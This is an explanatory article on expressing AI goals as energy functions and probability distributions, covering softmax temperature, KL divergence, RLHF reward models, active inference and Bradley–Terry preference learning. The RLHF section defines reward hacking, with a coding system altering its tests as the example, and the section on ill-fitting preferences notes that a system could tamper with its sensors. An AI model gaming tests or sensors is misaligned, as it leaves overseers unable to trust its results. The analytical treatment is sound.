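# Preferences as energy functions and probability distributions: a way of specifying AI goals

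## Energies, probabilities and preferences: the basic ideas

To build an AI system that pursues a goal, a designer has to specify which outcomes are good. Designers usually do this with a reward, a number assigned to each outcome, and train the system to maximize it. Another way, which comes from statistical physics, is to write the goal as a probability distribution that gives good outcomes high probability and bad outcomes low probability. The system then aims to produce outcomes in those proportions, or to bring about a world that matches them, instead of maximizing reward. A short formula converts rewards into probabilities and back. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have all used this formula, sometimes with different meanings.

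Developers of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, compute rewards in several ways. They train a second model on people's judgements of sample answers and use its scores as rewards. Where a computer can check the work, as with code that comes with tests, they reward whatever passes. Some also write principles in ordinary language and have a model grade answers against them. Each method gives an output a score, so the same conversion applies to all of them.

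### Turning rewards into probabilities

An energy function E gives every outcome x a number, and a lower number marks the outcome as more probable or more preferred. Setting E(x) = −r(x), where r is the reward, makes low energy and high reward the same thing. The conversion starts by giving each outcome a positive weight:

w(x) = exp(−E(x)/β) = exp(r(x)/β)

Dividing each weight by the total of all the weights then gives probabilities:

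p(x) = w(x)/Z, where Z = Σ w(x)

The weights before division are an unnormalised density, and their total, Z, is the partition function. For a continuous range of outcomes, an integral replaces the sum. The positive number β is the temperature, which controls how sharply the distribution favours the best outcomes. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) instead uses β for the inverse of the temperature, so a large β in its formulas has the same effect as a small β here.

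Take three outcomes, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| Outcome | Reward | Weight at β = 1 | Probability at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 1.00 | 0.016 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 7.39 | 0.117 |
| C | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 54.60 | 0.867 |
| Total | | Z = 11.11 | 1 | Z = 62.99 | 1 |

Halving the temperature β raises the average reward from 1.58 to 1.85 and reduces the probability of A to nearly zero. As β approaches zero, the probability of C approaches one, and the goal becomes ordinary maximisation. As β grows very large, the probability of each outcome approaches one third, regardless of its reward.

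Rewards of 100, 101 and 102 would give exactly the same table. Adding a constant to every energy multiplies every weight by the same factor, and dividing by Z cancels that factor. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of the same three stages. Doubling all the rewards, however, has the same effect as halving β. The relative probability of two outcomes therefore depends only on the gap between their rewards, measured in units of β. A gap of one unit makes the better outcome e (about 2.7) times as probable.

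Specifying a distribution is harder for a designer than specifying a goal to maximise. A system that picks the best available outcome needs only a correct ranking, and LeCun and colleagues point out that for a task such as steering a robot, the energies of the wrong answers are irrelevant as long as they are higher than that of the right one. For a distribution, the sizes of the gaps must be right as well. The probabilities must also sum to one. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, lowering the energy of one region raises its probability and necessarily reduces the probability of everything outside it.

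*Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) notes that a suitable energy function can express any probability distribution. Given the probabilities p(x), the energy is E(x) = −β log p(x), which is infinite for anything impossible. So someone who describes a goal as an energy function hasn't yet claimed anything about the goal until they say where the numbers come from and what the probabilities are supposed to describe.

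### Entropy, KL divergence and the reference distribution

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

With natural logarithms, three equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1.10. The distribution in the table has an entropy of 0.83 at β = 1 and 0.44 at β = 0.5. One reason to use the exponential rather than another increasing function is that, among all distributions with a given average energy, the exponential form has the greatest entropy, so it adds the least structure beyond that average.

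To compare two distributions, researchers mostly use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. If p is the β = 0.5 column and q gives each outcome a probability of one third, then KL(p‖q) is 0.66 and KL(q‖p) is 1.04. The divergence is an average over the first distribution, so KL(q‖p) gives outcome A a weight of one third, even though A has almost no probability under p.

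Many uses of the idea do not start from a blank slate. They begin with a reference distribution π0, which describes how likely each outcome was beforehand, and reweight it by reward:

p(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z, with Z now equal to Σ π0(x) exp(r(x)/β)

The result is a tilted distribution. For a language model, π0 is usually the model before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a purpose. π0 can easily outweigh the reward. Suppose it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At β = 1 the tilted distribution is about 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06, so A, the worst outcome, is still by far the most likely. C becomes more likely than A only when β is below about 0.44.

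### How outcomes are counted

The distribution depends on the energies and also on someone's choice of what counts as one outcome. Suppose a more detailed description splits A, the outcome with reward 0, into ten variants, each with weight 1. At β = 1 the total weight rises to 20.11, the ten variants together have about half the probability, and C's probability falls from 0.665 to 0.367, even though no reward has changed.

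The same problem is harder to spot with continuous quantities. Suppose all squares with sides between 0 and 1 metre are equally good. If constant energy means a uniform density over side lengths, squares with sides under half a metre get half the probability. If it means a uniform density over areas, they get a quarter. A rule called a base measure settles this by specifying how much each region of outcomes counts before the energy is applied.

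The effect is very large for text. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If we assume a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which is a reasonable size, each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by 50,000. If each string counted equally, the reward would have to fall by about 10.8β per token to stop long strings from outweighing short ones, and nearly all of those strings would be gibberish. A pretrained reference distribution π0 avoids this by giving gibberish almost no weight, so much of what seems to be the effect of the reward is actually due to π0.

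The same distribution p can also be split into a reward and starting probabilities π0 in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018), a tutorial on treating decisions as statistical inference, assumes that all actions are equally likely beforehand. This loses no generality, because any other starting probabilities can be included in the reward. Adding β log π0(x) to the reward and dropping π0 leaves p unchanged. Two designers could therefore agree on a target distribution and still disagree about how much of it expresses what is good rather than only what is usual.

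### Why the total is hard to compute

Z is easy to calculate for three outcomes. For replies of 100 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary, it is a sum over roughly 10^470 strings. For colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels, with the usual 256 levels per colour, the sum has about 10^7,400 terms. Slides for the 2006 tutorial by LeCun and colleagues call this the "Partition Function Problem" and give the reason: "There are too many bad answers!" Z can also be infinite if the reward grows without limit along an endless range of outcomes, and then no distribution corresponds to the reward.

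Ordinary language models avoid this difficulty by working one token at a time. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) describes how they break the probability of a whole sequence into a product of conditional probabilities, each of which is easy to normalise. With 50,000 candidates for the next token, the model needs a sum of 50,000 terms at each step. A reward for the finished reply brings the difficulty back, because weighting the first token correctly requires the total weight of all the replies that could follow from it.

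Much can still be done without Z, because it cancels from any comparison of two outcomes:

p(x)/p(y) = exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

In the table, C is 2.72 times as probable as B at β = 1, and that ratio can be calculated from their rewards without knowing A's. (With a reference distribution, the ratio also includes π0(x)/π0(y).) Judging which of two answers is better therefore doesn't require the total, Z. Finding the direction in which a small change to an image would make it more probable doesn't require Z either, because Z is the same for every image and drops out of the slope. Pham explains that some sampling methods rely on this, moving downhill in energy while adding random noise.

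Fitting an energy function to data is harder, because the normalising constant Z changes whenever the model's parameters do. LeCun and colleagues concluded that probabilistic modelling "comes with a high price" and advised against it where the application does not need it. But they argued that separately trained energy functions have arbitrary scales, and that the only consistent way to make them comparable is to turn them into normalised probabilities.

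### Policies, reward models and reward hacking

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a robot's policy, the actions are movements. A language model is also a policy, with prompts as situations and pieces of text as actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase the reward it receives.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this to goals that nobody can easily write as a formula. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes two stages. In the first, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a reward model, usually a neural network, to predict which output a person will prefer. In the second, developers fine-tune the language model to score well with the reward model, commonly adding a KL penalty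 that keeps the new policy close to the old one. With that penalty, the ideal result is the tilted distribution.

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, the quantity that training optimises. The true reward is the one the designers would endorse if they could see everything relevant. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward, or while lowering it, as when a coding system alters the tests it was supposed to pass. Errors in the proxy carry over to the distribution. In the three-outcome example, if the proxy wrongly gives A a score of 3 instead of 0, A has probability 0.665 at β = 1. Lowering β to 0.5 to get better outcomes then raises A's probability to 0.867.

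### Where the idea came from

The encyclopedia entry *Boltzmann, Ludwig* traces the exponential formula, or "Boltzmann factor", to an 1868 paper in which Ludwig Boltzmann extended James Clerk Maxwell's account of colliding molecules to gases under external forces. The probabilities described the physical state of a gas in equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004), Boltzmann switched between several meanings of "probability", sometimes a share of time and sometimes a share of particles. Josiah Willard Gibbs gave the distribution its modern general form in 1902.

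The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same mathematics in 1959 without using physics. His choice axiom applies to a person whose choices from the same menu can vary. Under the axiom, the probability of choosing a dish from the full menu equals the probability of choosing something from a shortlist that contains the dish, times the probability of choosing the dish when only the shortlist is available. It follows that the odds between two dishes do not depend on what else is on the menu. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) states the theorem in exponential form. If every option has some chance of being chosen over every other, the axiom holds exactly when each option can be assigned a number v such that the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(v). The choice probabilities determine these numbers only up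 to an added constant, as with energies.

Economists know Luce's choice rule as the multinomial logit model, while neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers call it softmax. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus* that Luce's axiom places no restriction on choices between pairs. This matters for RLHF, where people usually compare two outputs at a time. To fit the rule, pairwise choices must satisfy a different condition. For any three options, the probability of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a must equal the probability of choosing b over a, c over b and a over c.

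"A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning" (2006) grouped a range of machine learning methods under that name. In these methods, training lowers the energy of correct answers and raises the energy of incorrect ones. The main attraction was that designers did not have to normalise the energies into probabilities, so they could use almost any neural network as an energy function. Energies therefore entered the field largely as a way to avoid probabilities, but anyone who specifies a goal as a distribution does have to normalise them.

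### Four things a "preference distribution" can describe

At β = 1, outcome A has probability 0.09. This probability could describe a person's choices, an agent's actions, a generative model's outputs or the desired state of the world. Many disputes about this framing arise when readers assume a different meaning from the one intended.

As a description of a person's choices, the distribution means that someone who faces all three options picks A nine times in a hundred, and may well regret it each time. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues illustrate this with square codes made of 441 black or white cells, where each black cell is worth one euro. Someone with unlimited time picks the code with the most black cells. Someone with time to inspect only four cells of each code will sometimes pick a worse one, and will do so more often when the counts are close. Everyone in the example prefers more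 euros, so these choices are errors, but their frequency shows how strongly the person prefers one option to another, which flawless choices would not reveal.

An agent that takes action A nine times in a hundred is designed to do so, perhaps so that it keeps trying alternatives in case its estimates of value are wrong. The frequencies of its actions are not the frequencies of the results, because the results also depend on the environment. In Levine's treatment, the target probability of a whole sequence of events is the exponentiated total reward multiplied by the probability that the environment would produce those events given the actions.

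If a generative model gives A a probability of 0.09, about 9% of its samples will be A. That may be what users want if A, B and C are three styles of poem, but it is a serious fault if A is a wrong dose of medicine. Dumoulin and colleagues observe that developers could in principle use their estimate of an annotator's preference distribution directly as the model's policy. The model's outputs would then reproduce the annotator's choice frequencies, including whatever part of them came from haste or confusion.

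Used as a target for the world, the figure means that state A should occur with probability 0.09. But someone who picks the wrong medicine nine times in a hundred has not asked for nine patients in a hundred to receive it. A target distribution therefore needs its own justification. So does any spread in it, which might represent variety that people value, deviations they will tolerate, or uncertainty about which state is best.

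## Goals as a desired distribution over the world

One possible justification for specifying a goal as a target distribution over states of the world is that every ordinary goal already amounts to one. In 2021 John Wentworth argued that maximising expected utility is equivalent to making the world easy to describe in a particular code. Utility here plays the same role as reward. The equivalence is correct, but an agent that tries to reproduce a distribution can behave very differently from one that maximises utility.

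### Utility as code length

A good code uses few symbols for common things. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". For any distribution P, the most efficient code gives outcome x a length of −log P(x), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Wentworth's argument uses a code built for the world as the agent wants it to be. If the agent wants a house on a certain plot, a pile of lumber there needs a longer description under this code than a finished house does, so building the house shortens the description.

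To turn this into mathematics, take a finite set of states with utilities u(x), pick any positive number α, and define

P(x) = exp(αu(x))/Z, where Z = Σ exp(αu(x))

This is the conversion from rewards to probabilities again, with α as the inverse of the temperature β. The code length of a state is log Z − αu(x). If M is the distribution of states that the agent's actions actually bring about, the average code length is

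L(M) = −Σ M(x) log P(x) = log Z − α × (expected utility under M)

The agent's actions don't affect Z, and α is positive, so the actions that give the shortest average description are exactly those that give the highest expected utility.

Adding and subtracting Σ M(x) log M(x) splits the average code length into two parts:

L(M) = H(M) + KL(M‖P)

H(M) is the entropy of M, the distribution of what actually happens, and KL(M‖P) is M's divergence from the target P. (Wentworth's write-up has the two distributions in the KL term in the wrong order.) If the agent can't change the entropy, it can maximise utility only by reducing the divergence, which means making the world resemble P.

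### Why matching differs from maximising

An agent can usually change the entropy. Suppose three states A, B and C have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and α = 1. The target P then gives them probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665.

| What the agent brings about | Expected utility | Average code length | Entropy | KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C for certain | 2.00 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| The target P exactly | 1.58 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
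| A, B and C equally often | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 0.31 |

An agent that minimises code length makes C certain, while one that minimises the divergence reproduces P and so brings about the worst state 9% of the time. As the last row shows, this second agent would even choose an equal chance of all three states over C for certain if those were the only options, because its divergence is lower (0.31 against 0.41), although this halves the expected utility.

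Wentworth proposed a way to hold the entropy fixed. Suppose an agent can let either a coin toss or a die roll determine the state x. The coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the die roll 1.79. We can redescribe the situation so that both always happen, the larger state includes both results along with x, and the agent chooses only which result sets x. Every choice now has an entropy of 2.48 nats. We then extend P to the larger state by making all twelve combinations of coin and die equally likely and independent of x. The divergence from this extended target equals the original average code length, so the matching agent now ranks its options by expected utility.

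The repair works, but the agent can now only get closer to the target, never match it. In the extended target, the coin and die carry no information about x, while in reality one of them always determines x. The choice of description matters here too, since what a matching agent should do depends on whether the description includes the unused coin.

### Objections to the translation

Wentworth's equivalence holds whatever the value of the constant α, but α can change which option a matching agent chooses. Decision theorists treat utilities as having no natural unit, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change an expected-utility agent's choices. For a matching agent, however, raising α to 2 lowers the divergence of "C for certain" to 0.14 and raises that of the equal chance to 1.04, which reverses their order. The order switches at α = log 3, or about 1.10. A matching agent's choices therefore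 can't be determined from a utility function alone.

Expected-utility and matching agents differ more when the stakes are small. Suppose one state has utility 0.001 and another has 0, and the agent can reach the better state with probability 0.99 or 0.5. Every expected-utility agent picks 0.99. At α = 1, the target distribution is almost exactly fifty-fifty, so the matching agent picks 0.5. That option's divergence from the target is near zero, compared with 0.64 for the other.

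When utilities have no upper limit, there may be no distribution to match, as with unbounded rewards. This can happen if each additional paperclip adds one unit of utility without limit. Utilities that fall without limit don't cause this problem, because their weights shrink towards zero. The problem also arises if someone wants as many cubbyholes as possible on a wall. Each extra hole would have to shorten the code, but no code can be shorter than zero, so a code that starts at a finite length eventually can't be shortened any further.

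Wentworth's answer was to leave the weights unnormalised. If the useful number of paperclips is capped at N, the code length of a world with x paperclips, up to the cap, is log Z − αx. As N grows, log Z grows without limit, but it is the same for every x and cancels when we compare two worlds. This preserves the ranking of options but doesn't supply a distribution that the world could match, so "make the world look like P" no longer describes the goal.

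Code length is also a poor measure of how difficult or important a goal is. Suppose ten heavy rocks must fill one line of a ten-by-ten grid of shelves. Filling the top row, the bottom row or the left column narrows the possible arrangements equally, but the top row takes far more lifting. Wentworth replied that the energy spent on lifting has other uses, so a full account would include what the agent could have achieved with it elsewhere. He may be right, but that account would have to cover much more of the world than the rocks.

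### A different way to mix probability and utility

Wentworth's translation resembles an older result, the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, which Demski's *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* presents geometrically. Each event E is a point with coordinates P(E) and Q(E) = P(E)V(E), where P(E) is now the agent's own probability that E will happen and V(E) is the agent's expected utility if it does. Rotating the plot changes both the probabilities and the utilities, but the agent's preferences between events stay the same as long as the probabilities stay positive.

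In Demski's example, a traveller chooses between a left and a right path in one of two equally likely worlds. Left has utility 1 and right −1 in the first world, while left has −0.5 and right 0.5 in the second. The traveller goes left because its expected utility is 0.25, compared with −0.25 for right. After a rotation of 30 degrees, going left becomes evidence for the second world, where left is the worse path, and the probability of that world given the choice is about 0.75. The utilities change to compensate, so left still has the higher expected utility, at 0.97 compared with 0.29.

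The rotation begins with the agent's beliefs and shows that we can't fully separate them from its utilities by observing its choices. Wentworth's P comes from exponentiating the utility function alone, so it contains no beliefs, and the agent's predictions stay in M. The rotation therefore doesn't support the idea that an agent should match its goal distribution.

### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues had already built a theory of behaviour, called active inference, on a similar idea. In this theory, an agent has a model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations and how its actions change those states. It perceives by adjusting its beliefs to reduce a quantity called variational free energy. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) describes free energy as an approximation to the surprisal (negative log probability)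 of observations already made.

A designer gives the agent a goal by writing a second distribution in which the preferred observations are probable. Researchers call this a prior preference, a name that makes it easy to confuse with a prediction. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues point out that some earlier work equated the two, and they treat the preference as a separate target distribution. For example, an agent that expects rain but prefers sunshine needs one distribution for what it predicts and another for what it prefers.

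The agent scores each plan, meaning a sequence of future actions, by its expected free energy and favours plans with low scores. (Active-inference papers call such a sequence a "policy".) *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives a formula that, in simplified notation, is

G(plan) = −(expected information gain) − E[log C(o)]

C is the preference distribution over observations o, and E is an average over the observations the agent predicts the plan will lead to. The last term, with its minus sign, is the average code length from Wentworth's argument. Researchers call its negative the pragmatic value. Information gain is the average KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about hidden states after an observation and its beliefs before it.

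Suppose an agent thinks a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. An observation that reveals the right door has an information gain of log 2, or 0.69 nats. If C comes from exponentiated rewards at temperature β = 1, the agent will give up as much as 0.69 units of reward for that observation, even if the knowledge will never be useful. At β = 0.1 it will give up at most 0.069, so the temperature also determines how much reward the agent will trade for information.

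The same score has another form:

G(plan) = KL(predicted observations‖C) + ambiguity

The KL term is called risk. Ambiguity is the average entropy of observations given the hidden state, so a plan scores badly if it leads to places where the agent's senses are unreliable.

The curiosity comes from the entropy term that distinguishes matching from maximising. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) contrasts "evidence" objectives, which maximise the expected log-probability of observations under the desired distribution, with "divergence" objectives, which minimise the KL divergence from it. The divergence objective also rewards varied observations. Observations vary partly because of noise and partly because different hidden states produce different observations, and the part due to hidden states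 is exactly the expected information gain.

In a numerical test, Millidge and colleagues used a desired distribution with two peaks, at 1 and 4. Optimising the evidence objective produced a single very narrow spike at the higher peak, while optimising the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost exactly. They suggest that divergence objectives might also explain probability matching. When one option gives a reward 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, people tend to choose the worse one about a tenth of the time, so they are rewarded 82% of the time instead of 90%. The mathematics shows that a divergence objective could produce this habit, but not that people have such an objective. Millidge and colleagues accept that the habit loses reward in simple, stable tasks, but suggest that the extra exploration may make up for the loss in changing ones.

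Researchers still disagree about why an agent should minimise expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that the natural extension of variational free energy into the future is a different quantity, which bounds the log-probability of future observations. That quantity would be an evidence objective and would not drive the agent to explore. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* likewise contrasts the expected value of variational free energy with the expression that the literature usually uses to define expected free energy.

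An alternative, the free energy of the expected future, starts from the divergence between predicted and desired futures. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) splits it into information gain and the match between expected and preferred observations, and extends the information gain to the unknown parameters of the agent's model. Without unknown parameters, the free energy of the expected future equals expected free energy minus the ambiguity term, which leaves only distribution matching.

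### Soft, hard and shaped goals

Whichever score an agent uses, someone must write the preference distribution. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested how different ways of writing it affect behaviour. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right. They could see which tile they were on but had to learn what their actions did. Each episode lasted five time steps, which allowed four moves. The agents therefore compared 256 plans, only six of which reached the goal.

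A hard goal put nearly all the probability on one tile. A soft goal spread it according to distance from that tile. Some agents also received goal shaping, which used a separate distribution for each time step to mark a route through intermediate tiles. The researchers trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

| Preference | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards |
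| Soft, shaped | Learned more slowly, and some agents still failed in several episodes after the seventeenth |
| Soft, unshaped | Success fell sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes; 15% of time steps on the goal tile |
| Hard, unshaped | A smaller fall around episode 50 and a similar recovery; 14.2% of time steps on the goal tile |

An agent can be on the goal tile only at the last of its five time steps, so the final figures can't exceed 20%. With ten agents in a nine-tile world, the difference between 15% and 14.2% is too small to support a firm conclusion. The effect of shaping is much clearer, but shaping also had a drawback. Shaped agents settled on a single route, while unshaped agents found all six and learned more about how the grid worked. Torresan and colleagues suggest that unshaped agents might therefore be more robust if something blocked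 a route.

Unshaped agents also came to rate some failing plans above successful ones, because the KL divergence can be lower for an uncertain prediction than for a confident prediction of a wrong tile. Suppose a hard goal gives the target tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. A prediction that the agent will certainly be on a wrong tile has a divergence of 4.61, while a prediction that it is equally likely to be on any of the nine tiles has a divergence of only 1.91. A well-understood successful plan that spends three steps on wrong tiles and reaches the target on the fourth has a total divergence of 13.9. A plan whose results the agent can't predict at all has a total of 7.6 over the same four steps, so the agent rates it much better.

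Torresan and colleagues read this as an extra, implicit drive to explore, and agents did come to understand rarely tried plans better once they tried them. But it also means that the term intended to measure progress towards the goal can favour a plan because the agent doesn't know where the plan leads. The agents often succeeded anyway because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended it, rather than simply following the top-rated plan, and the good plans together usually outweighed the bad ones. Soft goals reduced the problem, and hard goals with shaping removed it, since a successful plan then matched the preference at every step.

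Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying the preference distribution in active inference effectively amounts to designing a reward function, although active inference is sometimes presented as a way to do without rewards.

### Preferences that don't fit the observations

A designer can also write a preference that no state of the world would satisfy. Champion and colleagues give an example with two hidden states and two possible observations. The first observation appears 60% of the time in the first state and 40% of the time in the second, so any mixture of the two states produces it between 40% and 60% of the time. If the designer wants to see it 80% of the time, the first state would need a probability of 2 and the second a probability of −1.

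According to Champion and colleagues, the conflict arises only when a designer needs preferences over observations and preferences over states to fit together in one framework. Agents that use just one kind work without trouble, and if every state produces its own distinct observation, any preference is possible. The researchers consider preferences over states safer in this respect, but often hard to write, because a neural network's learned states may have no clear meaning to people.

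Expected free energy has part of this difficulty too. Champion and colleagues could recover all four of the formulas common in the literature by defining it with preferences over observations, but they knew of no rigorous justification for that definition. They could justify a definition that used preferences over states, but it gave only two of the four formulas.

The example also points to a practical danger in specifying an AI's goal. The link between states and observations is fixed in the agent's model, but a real system may be able to interfere with its sensors, which would be one way to see the preferred observation 80% of the time.

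### Does active inference include expected utility?

Some supporters of active inference say that expected utility theory is a special case of it. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this holds for reward maximisation. When the agent can see the state of the world, expected free energy is the KL divergence from a target distribution over states. Minimising it maximises reward if the target puts all its probability on the state sequences with the highest reward, which is the limit as β approaches zero.

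Even then, the standard method guarantees the best actions only when planning one step ahead. It compares fixed sequences of actions, but in the best plan, later actions may depend on what happens after earlier ones. Da Costa and colleagues show that a more elaborate version, called sophisticated inference, can find the best actions over any finite number of steps.

Kuhn (2025) argues in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* that the broader claim relies on an unfairly weak picture of expected utility. In a common test, a T-shaped maze has a reward in one arm and an equal penalty in the other, and a cue elsewhere reveals which arm has the reward. The agent has two moves and can't leave an arm after entering it. Supporters of active inference had said that an expected-utility agent would be indifferent to the cue. Kuhn replies that guessing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0,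 while checking the cue and then collecting the reward has an expected utility of 1. An agent that evaluates whole plans will therefore check the cue without a curiosity term.

In another version, the agent can leave the wrong arm and correct its mistake. Guessing then gives a total reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, and checking gives 1 for certain. An agent whose utility equals its reward is indifferent between guessing and checking, but an agent with diminishing returns to reward prefers to check. Diminishing returns are the standard way economists describe caution.

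Kuhn also constructs a case in which active inference looks worse. A paraglider can attempt a 1-kilometre mountain with a 60% chance of success or a 1.5-kilometre mountain with a 40% chance, and falls into a chasm if the attempt fails. Both choices have an average height of 0.6 kilometres and the same entropy, so an active-inference agent with height as its reward is indifferent. A cautious expected-utility agent takes the safer mountain. The example isn't decisive, because a designer could build the preference distribution from a cautious utility function instead of from height. Kuhn acknowledges this but doubts that it fits the philosophy behind active inference, which is meant to avoid subjective utilities.

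Kuhn then gets from one theory to the other by starting with an expected-utility agent and limiting how far deliberation can move it from its starting probabilities, measured by KL divergence. The best distribution the agent can reach is a tilted distribution. If that becomes the target, the agent behaves like an active-inference agent whenever it can observe the state of the world. When it can't, the two scores differ by the ambiguity term. So the special-case claim holds when the target is concentrated on the best results. At any other temperature, as in the three-state example, an agent that minimises divergence can reject the option with the highest expected utility.

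### Using the outcomes people already produce

These theories offer little guidance on where a good target should come from. Jeff Beck, a computational neuroscientist, proposed a source in *Dr. Jeff Beck* (2026), a Machine Learning Street Talk podcast interview. Beck worries about naively specified goals, such as an instruction to end world hunger that an AI carries out by killing everyone. Beck proposes that developers instead estimate the stationary distribution of human behaviour, meaning the long-run frequencies of people's actions and the outcomes that follow, including how many people go hungry. They would derive a reward function from those frequencies, which should lead the AI to achieve, on average, the outcomes people achieve now. They would then change the desired outcomes slightly, see what happened, and repeat.

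A fuller version of the idea has two stages. Developers first train an agent to match human actions and outcomes together, using the free energy of the expected future. They then train another agent to produce a slightly better distribution of outcomes while keeping the distribution of actions the same. A target for outcomes alone does not restrict how an agent achieves them. For example, an agent could reduce the share of living people who are hungry either by feeding hungry people or by letting them die. Requiring familiar actions rules out many drastic methods.

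The protection comes from the direction of the KL divergence, because KL(M‖P) becomes very large if the agent makes likely an outcome that is very rare under P, and infinite if P gives that outcome zero probability. Nobody has to foresee each catastrophe and write a rule against it, provided outcomes are described in enough detail to include it. Matching how often people take each action is not enough, because a hospital system could amputate exactly as often as human surgeons do and choose the wrong patients. The target has to cover which actions people take in which circumstances, and that requires far more data.

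An agent that strictly matches its target would also treat human failures as goals. Suppose 9% of people go hungry, and this is all the target records. A world with no hunger has a divergence of 0.094 from the target, compared with 0.057 for a world in which 20% go hungry, so the agent would prefer the world with more hunger. If hunger fell to 5% for unrelated reasons, the agent would have a small incentive to push it back up. The same would apply to fraud, war and preventable disease.

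Deriving a reward from the observed frequencies doesn't automatically solve this. Outcomes reflect both what people want and what they can achieve. If the method overestimates human abilities, it will treat hunger that people failed to prevent as hunger they were willing to accept. Beck's small changes are meant to correct such results, but someone has to decide which outcomes should become more common, which is the original problem of specifying a goal. Keeping the changes small limits the damage from each mistake, but this helps only if the consequences show up before the next change, and in an economy or a climate they may take years to appear.

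Much of the relevant behaviour is also hard to observe. Most of what a scientist or manager does is thinking, which leaves no record, and it isn't always clear which visible movements were deliberate. A cure that nobody has ever produced does not appear in the data, so a strict target would discourage it for the same reason that it discourages an unprecedented disaster. Developers could allow for new cures by describing outcomes more broadly, for example as "patient recovers", but this would also allow new and harmful ways to achieve the same result.

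## Learning a person's preference density from pairwise choices

Records of behaviour cover only what people have already done, while pairwise comparisons, as in RLHF, can also cover new options. Under one assumption about how people choose, a reward model trained on comparisons estimates a probability distribution over outcomes, the person's preference density. Comparisons alone don't determine how sharply peaked this density is, which matters a great deal if a system samples from it.

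### Training a reward model on comparisons

Each training example contains a prompt, the answer a person preferred and the answer they rejected. The reward model reads the prompt with one answer and outputs a number r. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

The function σ turns a gap in reward into a predicted probability. If one answer's reward is one unit higher than another's, the predicted probability that a person will pick it is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks that answer and 1.31 if they pick the other one. Training raises the reward of preferred answers and lowers the reward of rejected ones, with the largest adjustments where the prediction was most wrong.

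This is the Bradley–Terry model, the Luce rule for pairs. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, call it the most commonly adopted statistical model for the task. Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score. In Feng and colleagues' version, the score is the probability that the model then answers "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. The predicted chance that one response beats another is the first response's average "Yes" probability divided by the sum of the averages for both. This is still the Luce rule, with these averages in place of exp(r).

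### Why the reward is a log density

Suppose a person has a preference density p* and follows the Luce rule, choosing a over b with probability p*(a)/(p*(a) + p*(b)). Dumoulin and colleagues proved that the reward function with the lowest expected loss then satisfies exp(r(x)) ∝ p*(x), if every pair of outcomes has some chance of being shown.

The proof is short. For any pair, the expected loss is the entropy of the person's choice, which training can't change, plus the KL divergence from the person's choice probabilities to the model's. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree, so the odds must agree too:

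exp(r(a) − r(b)) = p*(a)/p*(b)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) − log p*(a) = r(b) − log p*(b). This holds for every b, so r and log p* differ by a constant.

In the earlier example with outcomes A, B and C, someone with preference densities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 picks B over A 73% of the time, C over B 73% of the time and C over A 88% of the time. The rewards that reproduce those percentages are 0, 1 and 2, or any three numbers with the same gaps. The theorem doesn't require the pairs to appear equally often, so with unlimited data, the developer's choice of which pairs to show doesn't affect the answer.

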